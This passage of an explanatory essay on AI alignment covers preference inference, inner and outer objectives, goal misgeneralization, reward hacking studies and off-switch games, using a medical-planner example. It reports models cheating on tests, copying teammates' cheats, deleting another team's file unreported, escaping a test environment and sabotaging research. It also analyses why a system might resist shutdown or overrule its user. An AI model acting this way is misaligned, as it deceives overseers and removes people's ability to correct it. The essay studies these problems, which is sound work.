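Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the last three rows, even though they seem silly. They measure simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity), as AIXI's prior does. Any pair of $p$ and $R$ that explains her behaviour also generates it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Given a description of the behaviour, it takes only a few extra lines of code to write "she wants nothing and does this anyway" or "she wants to do exactly this", so these explanations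 are among the simplest possible.

The sensible explanation probably isn't simple, because it has to include how strong each of her biases is, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what she will pay for wine less. This is a conjecture. But even if it is false, the last row of the table is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both the goal and the decision procedure. The planner therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether she dreads nursing homes or longs for them.

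As with AIXI, the result depends on the choice of programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but this doesn't help much, because choosing a language to get the right answer requires knowing that answer already.

### What could settle the matter?

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's goals.

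A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, but with some random error. In the standard version, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of how many times more often a person picks one than the other. Suppose the patient misses her pills on three days out of four because she forgets them. The formula implies that she values missing them more than taking them, by $\ln 3$ or about 1.1 units. This treats forgetting as a preference, and watching her for longer only makes the planner more confident in the error.

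Knowledge of psychology helps with this. If the planner knows how memory fails, it can predict that she will miss fewer pills with an alarm, and test the prediction. Researchers have built models that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. But somebody has to decide which patterns are biases. A patient who spends her savings on a holiday may be short-sighted, or she may value the holiday more than a comfortable old age. A superintelligence could presumably go further and study how her brain produces her decisions. If it found nothing that worked like a longing for a nursing home, that would count strongly against the idea that she secretly wants one. The superintelligence would still need some basis for treating one process in her brain as a goal and another as a habit or a fear.

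She could also tell the planner what she wants. For the pills, it would probably be enough to say "I mean to take them but I forget." However, speaking is also behaviour, so the planner has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions affects what people say about their values. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. The planner could wait to see what she would say after learning more and thinking longer, but it would have to decide which information to give her and in what order.

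These replies make the problem look manageable in ordinary cases. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning values from behaviour without any assumptions, which nobody needs to do. A planner that assumes people mostly mean what they say and seldom want the opposite of what they pursue would reject every implausible row in the table. But its choice of treatment would then depend on the evidence and on those assumptions, and more intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct the assumptions if they were slightly wrong.

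### How well do current models infer preferences?

Recent tests suggest that language models make poor use of evidence about individuals. *APeB* (2026) asked models to pick the item a shopper had bought from a set of similar items the shopper had considered. GPT-5.2 was right 23.8% of the time with only a statement of what the shopper was looking for, and 24.7% of the time with six of the shopper's earlier records from the same product category. A recommender system trained for such tasks gained much more from shoppers' histories, so the histories did contain useful information.

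*LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on synthetic records of people's use of everyday apps. The models needed the records to tailor their answers well, but neither longer records nor larger models reliably led to better answers. Retrieving detailed records worked better than using a compressed summary. Better tailoring sometimes reduced privacy.

A model can also appear to have learned a person's preferences when it is only predicting what most people like. To prevent this, *APM* (2026) arbitrarily assigns style preferences to its imaginary users, so a model can beat the baseline only by learning from the conversation history.

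GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better. A shopper's choice is also easier to check than a patient's values, because purchases are recorded. A planner could predict every purchase correctly without establishing whether the patient was buying what she wanted or giving in to advertising.

### What if there is no complete utility function to find?

Everything so far assumes that the patient has a utility function, even if it is hard to discover. Expected utility theory requires *completeness*, which means that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He doesn't prefer either option, but he isn't indifferent between them.

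Philosophers distinguish this from indifference with the *small improvement test*. Suppose the patient prefers neither A nor B. Let A+ be A with three extra months of life. If she were indifferent between A and B, even this small improvement should make her prefer A+ to B. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B are *incommensurable* for her.

One way to represent this is with a range of weights instead of a single one. Suppose she can say only that her weight on independent years is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7:

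| | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| A+ | 8.95 | 6.475 |
| B | 7.6 | 7.3 |

A+ beats A at every weight in the range. But neither A nor A+ beats B at every weight, so the three extra months don't settle her choice.

A single weighted score always ranks one option higher or declares a tie, so planners that use one can't represent a hard choice, in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal. Listing every option that no other option beats on all counts doesn't solve the problem either. Wang points out that this method would list both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, though the choice between them isn't hard.

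The usual way of collecting data hides the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare answers for AI training generally have to pick one and can't call them incomparable. If the patient had to choose, she might pick at random between A and B, and between A+ and B, but always pick A+ over A. No utility function fits this pattern exactly, so an observer might wrongly conclude that her preferences were confused.

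People seem to have incomplete preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites experiments that found them, and concludes that utility functions describe people only approximately. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. If he was right, any complete utility function must weight some of these values arbitrarily or leave some out. Some philosophers reply that hard choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better. Wang disagrees, because the student's choice would seem just as hard if he could foresee exactly how each option would turn out.

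An approximation may be good enough for most decisions. A treatment that gave the patient seven years of life, six of them independent, would be worse than B at every weight, so the planner could reject it without knowing more about her. But no amount of intelligence would let it discover whether she prefers A+ or B, because she doesn't prefer either. She might form a preference by thinking about the choice, as Wang says people often do. If the planner has to choose before then, her values don't make either treatment the best, so it will have to decide some other way, such as by following the hospital's usual practice or tossing a coin.

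## Why might a trained system pursue a different objective from the one it was given?

Even if the planner's designers found a score that matched the patient's values exactly, they would still have to build a planner that pursued it. Programmers usually build a modern AI system by choosing a score and running a training process that adjusts the system until it scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it. The finished system may be pursuing something other than the score, or nothing in particular.

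### Outer and inner objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how a trained system can pursue a different objective from the one it was given. Numbers called parameters determine what a neural network does. Training searches for parameter values that score well on a measure called the *outer objective*.

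The resulting network may not search for anything itself. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, not because it looks for ways to do so. But on a hard task, a network might score better if it considers several actions, predicts their results and picks the best. The standard by which it picks is its *inner objective*. In symbols:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{training}}\big[R(x, \pi_\theta(x))\big] \qquad\qquad \pi_{\theta^*}(x) = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[U_{\text{inner}} \mid x, a\big]$$

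Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $x$ is a situation, $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the action the network takes in it, and $R$ is the outer objective. The formula on the left describes ideal training, and the one on the right describes the network it produces, if that network searches. $U_{\text{inner}}$ affects the training score only through the network's actions in training, so two inner objectives that lead to the same actions there get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

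Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a point for reaching a door in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things both score perfectly. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, the first agent goes to the door and the second goes to the red object.

Something similar could happen to the planner. Suppose its designers scored it on past cases by years of life, and in all those cases the treatment with the shortest hospital stay also gave the longest life. Training might produce a planner that looks for the shortest stay. It then advises a patient who cares only about independent years:

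| | Independent years (her values) | Years of life (outer objective) | Days in hospital (inner objective: fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | **12** | 30 |
| B | **7** | 8 | 20 |
| Day surgery | 5 | 6 | **1** |

Each treatment is optimal by one of the three standards, and the planner's failure to choose B has two separate causes:

- **Her values and the outer objective differ** because the designers scored the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues call closing this gap *outer alignment*.
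- **The outer and inner objectives differ** because short stays and long lives went together in the training cases. Closing this gap is *inner alignment*.

A system's behaviour also may not reflect its inner objective. The planner might recommend B because it misjudged how long she would have to stay in hospital. Or it might recommend A, the treatment its designers' score favours, because it expects them to retrain it otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues call this second possibility *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned system pursues the outer objective only as a means to some other goal, so its good behaviour might end when it no longer expects anyone to change it.

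They don't claim that every trained system has an inner objective. They assume that a system that searches has a coherent goal, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. An inner objective, if there is one, belongs to the whole trained network, unlike the goal of a subsystem that an agent builds to do part of its work.

### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a system that kept its skills in a new setting but used them to pursue the wrong goal. The systems were trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions earn. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all, and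 in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin through further training in levels with the coin elsewhere, even though it received no reward information in those levels.

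In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When that ratio was reversed, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless.

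The CoinRun agent's behaviour clearly departed from the outer objective, but it is much less clear that the agent had one inner objective, or that it searched for anything. Follow-up tests supported the idea that it had the goal of moving right over the idea that it was heading for the wall at the end. But it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin still had some influence. The network also had an actor-critic design, and its two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

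### Cheating by current models

Today's models are far more capable than the CoinRun agent, and researchers mostly study how often the models cheat. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes *reward hacking* as scoring well on a task without solving it in the intended way, and notes that it has caused real incidents. In July 2026, for example, agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

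*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two uses of the term. In the strict sense, a model exploits a flaw in the reward it trained on, and nobody can diagnose this without knowing about the training. In the loose sense, a model cheats on its current task, which needn't result from a faulty reward. The essay speculates that training a model to be eager to satisfy people might also increase this second kind of cheating, even if none of the training tasks allowed cheating.

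In a study published in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks taken from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts to sabotage research.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that models became more misaligned on its tests when they started to cheat, while models that never learned to cheat did not. However, when the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models that cheated scored about as well on these tests as models that had never learned to. This makes it unlikely that the reward alone determined what the models learned. Teaching a model from invented documents that cheating is compatible with good behaviour didn't give the same protection,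 even though the model defended that belief in debates.

These experiments change a model by training it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, instead used finished models and changed only what they could see. Vaid gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

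| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Models differed a lot, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

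Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may learn a working method from their teammate's code. Permission seems to matter, because 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. But agents also copied rejected cheats, which permission doesn't explain. Vaid also trained a detector on a smaller open model's internal activity to recognise when someone had said that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (permission to cheat), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label acts as permission.

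To compare models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Some of the results were:

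| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the worry that models that cheat when little is at stake may behave worse when the stakes are higher.

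A cheating rate measures how often a system departs from its intended task, but it doesn't by itself reveal the system's inner objective. Suppose two planners each cheat in 5% of tests. One cheats when it misunderstands the rules, and the other cheats whenever it is sure nobody will check. Clearer rules would reduce cheating only in the first planner.

The rate of cheating also depends on the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Stricter wording reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more. Presumably the wording didn't give the models new goals.

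A low rate might also mean that a model cheats in ways testers miss. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to detect cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Hu and colleagues warn that penalising the cheats a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't catch.

### Does a trained system want reward?

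In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we shouldn't expect a system to pursue reward itself just because it was trained with reward. In his view, reward shapes the system's habits of thought and needn't become its goal.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Later, the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but training hasn't strengthened any tendency to do that. And if it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of clearing rubbish. Similarly, many people know that a drug would feel extremely good and avoid it because of what it would do to them.

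Turner argues that training selects equally for wanting reward and for wanting anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching red things when every door is red. This responds to the common argument that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that earning the most reward does differ in practice from doing the task best. Suppose the people who rate a planner's advice slightly prefer advice that sounds confident. A planner that works out what the raters will like then scores a little better than one that works out what is best for the patient, and training should gradually favour it. The researcher Steven Byrnes answered that a planner might come to care about the task early on, while doing it well still earned the most reward, and then avoid experiences that would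 change what it cares about. This seems possible for a planner that understands and can influence its own training, but less likely for one whose designers control everything it practises on.

Other critics agreed with Turner but thought few people made the mistake he was attacking. Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, said their 2019 paper already relied on the idea that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. In his view, calling reward an "objective" is only a choice of words.

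Turner returned to the subject in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. A model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code has completed the task in an unintended way, without trying to change the number that training uses as its reward. When Anthropic gave a Claude model opportunities to change that number, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before training with rewards begins.

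Some readers doubted that the difference matters much. One thought that recent models want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what training rewards than to what people intend. If so, these models could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a system that wanted reward for its own sake.

### Testing for reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models act on what they believe a grader wants. A grader is whatever scores a model's work, in training or in a test. Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

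$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{leaders prefer } f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses style $f$. If the copies used it 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that simply liked the style would use it equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. In one test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The later version's decision to keep or break its promise depended much more on what it believed graders reward than the early version's did.

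As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. For one coding style, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. They stress that reward-seeking differs from cheating. A model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering what a grader wants. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as it believes that graders reward good behaviour, so it might not cheat on the tests above.

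This is some evidence against Turner's original expectation but doesn't refute it, because the test doesn't distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. The effect also may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it.

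### Does the split make the problem harder?

Turner also objects to how people use the distinction. One plan for building a safe system is to find an outer objective that captures what people want and then train a system to care about exactly that objective. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner argues that both steps are extremely hard and that neither is necessary.

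Suppose a panel of doctors rates how independent each plan will leave the patient, and that rating is the outer objective. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the planner cares about the rating. It then has a reason to fool the doctors, just as the subsystem that designs stairs for a house-builder has a reason to fool its judge. The designers would have built a system that tries to fool the rating, and would then have to make the rating impossible to fool. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue, and would rather use whatever rewards produce a planner that cares about the patient's independence.

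Turner adds that people didn't get their values by adopting a perfect score. Human brains have something like a reward system, but most people care about their friends and dogs rather than activity in that system.

Christiano had already acknowledged some of the difficulty in an interview that Turner quotes. He said that one can't generally label some parts of a system as outer alignment and others as inner, and that he mostly used the terms for this two-step plan. Hubinger and colleagues say it might be possible instead to prevent trained systems from having inner objectives at all.

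Turner's argument is stronger against the plan than against the distinction. If the planner recommends day surgery, its designers need to know whether to change the score or add training cases in which short stays and long lives don't go together. The distinction helps them decide, even if nobody intends to build a planner that cares about its score. But Turner doesn't give a reliable way to produce a planner that cares about the patient's independence, and the CoinRun agents show how easily training on a reward can produce a different goal.

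### Do present models have stable inner objectives?

In their formal definition, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behaviour in new situations: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a policy with no goal behind it. This suggests that if some goal predicts the behaviour better than a goalless policy does, we have a reason to attribute that goal to the system.

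In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna seldom cheats when it works alone but nearly always copies accepted cheats. The goal "pass the tests" doesn't fit the first result, and "obey the rules" doesn't fit the second. "Submit whatever the people in charge accept" fits both, and a model with that one fixed goal would act differently as its information changed. But it doesn't explain why a third of the agents cheated after a reviewer had rejected the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 is easier to describe, since "obey the rules" fits everything it did in the experiments, though one kind of programming problem is a narrow test.

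The effect of seeing a cheat also weakened outside the original conversation. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate fell from 70% to 39%. This looks more like a tendency that depends on the model's current context than a goal it carries from task to task.

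Training can give a model a more definite objective. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Exercises like this are useful practice because the teams' findings can be checked against a known answer. An ordinary model comes with no such answer, so it is hard to confirm any claim about its ultimate objective.

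Present models therefore seem to have tendencies that researchers can measure and compare, but there is little evidence that most have a single stable inner objective. More training might produce one, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. If a planner had no stable objective, there would be no definite answer about which treatment was best by its own standard, though B could still be best by the patient's. Such a planner could also be hard to trust, because it might give honest advice for years at one clinic, then start exaggerating its results when the hospital connected it to records in which other planners' exaggerations had passed review.

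## When a more capable system disagrees with the person it incorporates, whose judgement counts?

The patient whose planner runs most of her life wants treatment B, but the planner ranks treatment A higher. How much her view should count depends on what the disagreement is about.

They might disagree about facts. Suppose she judges by years of life but believes that A has only a 10% chance of going well. She then expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 years from A and prefers B, which gives 8. The real chance is 50%, so by her own standard she should choose A.

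The person and the system might disagree about means. For example, both might want her to stay in her own house, but she would spend her savings on a stairlift and the system would spend them on physiotherapy.

They might also agree on every forecast and plan but disagree about what is worth wanting, because she counts only the years she lives independently and the system counts all of them.

A system's superior ability is a good reason for the person to defer to it about facts and about how to achieve her goals. She can check that ability by looking up how often its forecasts came true and whether its plans worked better than hers. No such record could show that independence matters less than she thinks, because she would need a view about how much it matters before she could score the record. Even if there are objective reasons, there is no agreed way to test whether a system is an expert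 on them.

Most real disagreements involve both predictions and value judgements. A person who says "I would hate a nursing home" is partly predicting how she would feel, which the system may do better than she can. She is also judging how many extra years of life would make up for hating them. A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether she would still disagree after learning everything relevant that the system knows, though a superintelligence might know a lot that she couldn't understand.

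### The off-switch game

An *assistance game* is a model of a person and a machine that share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences. The machine doesn't know those preferences at first and has to learn about them from what she does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this kind to study when a machine would let someone turn it off. The machine has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or tell the person about the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

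Suppose the system plans to move the patient to a flat near the hospital. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the move being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −10.

| | Move is good for her (0.6) | Move is bad for her (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, if she never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is best because she will stop the move in exactly the cases where it would be bad for her. If $U$ is the value of the plan to the person, asking beats the better of the other two options by

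$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

The first term is the advantage of asking over switching off, which is 6 here, and the second is the advantage of asking over acting, which is 4. Both are positive whenever the machine thinks the plan could be good or bad, so it then does better by asking a person who never errs. This holds even if the machine is 99% sure the plan is good, since asking is then worth 9.9 and acting 9.8.

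The argument works only if the person's decision to use the switch depends on what she wants. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether the plan was good or bad, a strike would provide no information about the plan, and the machine would have no reason to leave the switch connected.

### When people make mistakes

Real people sometimes approve bad plans and reject good ones. If the patient errs with probability $e$ either way, asking is worth

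$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

so the system should act alone once $e$ exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the plan has a probability $p$ of being good (and $p$ is at least a half), asking is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p-1)$. Asking is better only while $e$ is less than $1-p$, which means that the system should consult her only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 60% confidence, this allows her many mistakes. At 99%, she loses her say if she errs more than one time in a hundred.

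A system that is confident in its plans and rates people as error-prone will therefore seldom ask them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and think it is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also prove that a machine which is certain of someone's preferences should wait for her decision only if she is perfectly rational. Making the machine doubt itself more can lead it to defer more, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a machine with too much doubt would defer so often that it would be too inefficient to be useful.

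In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that robots should sometimes disobey. In their model, a robot uses a series of orders from a person to estimate what she values. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it does better by sometimes acting on its estimate instead, and the worse her orders are, the more it eventually gains by doing so.

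But the result assumes that the robot has the right model of her. The robot never follows an order, even the first, if no values in its model would make that order the best one. A system whose model includes only years of life would treat the patient's choice of B as a mistake however often she repeated it, and might conclude that she makes a lot of mistakes. Milli and colleagues find that robots obey too little when their models leave out something the person cares about, and too much when their models include irrelevant factors. They therefore recommend richer models and think designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

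A person's error rate also depends on the kind of disagreement. The patient might be wrong 30% of the time about which drug will work and 2% of the time about whether she would rather be at home. A system that is 95% sure of its plan should overrule her about the drug but ask her whether she would rather be at home. If it used her average error rate for both questions, it wouldn't ask her about either.

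Some of the trouble remains even if the person is almost always right. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, which is worse than booking without asking when $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%. Her answer might be misleading because of noise in communication, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

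Free information can't lower expected utility, which seems to give the assistant a reason to at least listen to her. Neth points out that listening is different from deferring, because an assistant that defers has to do what she says, while one that only listens can hear her refuse and book the hotel anyway. At an error rate of 2%, this assistant would book the hotel whatever she answered. Neth adds that some reasonable machines wouldn't even value listening. For example, a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it.

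Neth agrees that a machine shouldn't defer to someone whose answers are unreliable, provided the machine's prior is reasonable. But people liked the off-switch game because it seemed to make a machine safe without anyone having to specify human values correctly. If the machine defers only when its prior is right, the designers have to specify that prior correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

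### When the system has nothing left to learn

A person's answer is useful only if it tells the machine something new. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the person and the machine each know things that the other doesn't. In its example, someone wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only her assistant knows which system its code was written for. Old code does little harm on the wrong system, but new code on the wrong system crashes the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it runs old code at once and asks only about new code.

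If the person's information adds nothing to the machine's, the two of them provably lose nothing when the machine never asks her. Giving her more information doesn't always help, because in some games it makes the machine ask less often. The patient's most important private information is what she wants, and a system that has lived with her for years may have learned most of that too.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes what a machine uncertain about someone's values could do instead of asking her. It could avoid being switched off, study her until it has learned all it can, and then act on the result. Suppose a month of watching the patient would reveal for certain whether the move would be good for her. If the delay did no harm, watching would be worth 6, the same as asking someone who never errs. Since she sometimes errs, watching is better than asking her, and the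 system has a reason to stop her from switching it off during the month.

A defender of assistance games can answer that this is fine, because a system that has learned what she values serves her better by ignoring her mistakes than by obeying them. That seems correct, but the system can learn her values only if it began with a range of possible values that included hers and had a way of finding them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of this dispute, gives the example of an AI that intends to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour gives it a reason to ask people about colours, but perhaps not about paperclips.

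Designers want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine with a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it value something the person dislikes. In half of those cases, the error makes no difference. In the other half, or 5% of all cases, the machine ignores every instruction and causes a loss of 50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, and since the best possible outcome is worth only 2, nobody should turn such a machine on. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it.

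If programmers instead build the machine so that it must shut down on command, the person can get an expected value of 0.9. But this works only if the machine can't avoid situations where she could give the command. Carey considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward equals what the machine would otherwise expect to gain, it still avoids the switch when doing so brings any small benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts. Carey doesn't solve this, but argues that shutdown should depend on one small component that people can check, rather than on the machine's whole account of human values.

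Another approach is to protect the person's ability to reach her own goals, whatever they are. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* concludes that a system with this aim would probably let people pause it, unless it thought the pause would leave people who depend on the system temporarily unable to act. But that exception applies to this patient, because the more of her life the system runs, the more a pause would disrupt her life and the less reason the system has to allow one.

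### What she would want if she knew more

The patient might agree with the system if she had its information, and this could be a reason to follow its judgement instead of hers. Peter Railton argues in *Moral Realism* (1986) that what is good for a person is roughly what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want him or her to pursue. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so on this view clear fluids are good for him.

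The informed version of a person advises the actual person rather than replacing her. For example, a patient who knew everything about her illness would not need a second opinion, but she might well want her actual, less informed self to get one.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, which applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. This wouldn't settle the choice between A and B if people still disagreed about independence after that reflection. According to Arbital, the proposal is informal and probably can't be written as a simple function of what a machine observes.

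Connie Rosati criticised the idea of an ideal adviser in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, one of her arguments is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A fully informed version of the patient might have thought about so many deaths that she no longer minded how her own would go. It isn't obvious why the patient should obey this version of herself any more than she should obey a clever stranger.

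Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes a related part of Rosati's argument. The theory gives the adviser the person's present motives plus more information, but people often want different motives. A timid patient who wishes she were braver might get timid advice, however well informed the adviser was. Beaulieu replies that her wish to be braver is itself one of her motives, so the adviser would have it too. This seems right if the wish is strong, but it doesn't settle whether the wish or the timidity should take priority when they conflict.

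Rosati and David Sobel also doubted that one person could be fully informed in the required way. To compare twelve years in a nursing home with eight at home, the adviser would have to know what each is like for the patient. But part of the experience of being a contented resident may be no longer thinking about her old house, and an adviser who vividly remembers both lives can't have that experience while comparing them. The adviser could live one life and forget it before living the other, but she would eventually have to remember both together, and her verdict might depend on how she did that. A superintelligence that simulated both lives in great detail would still face this difficulty.

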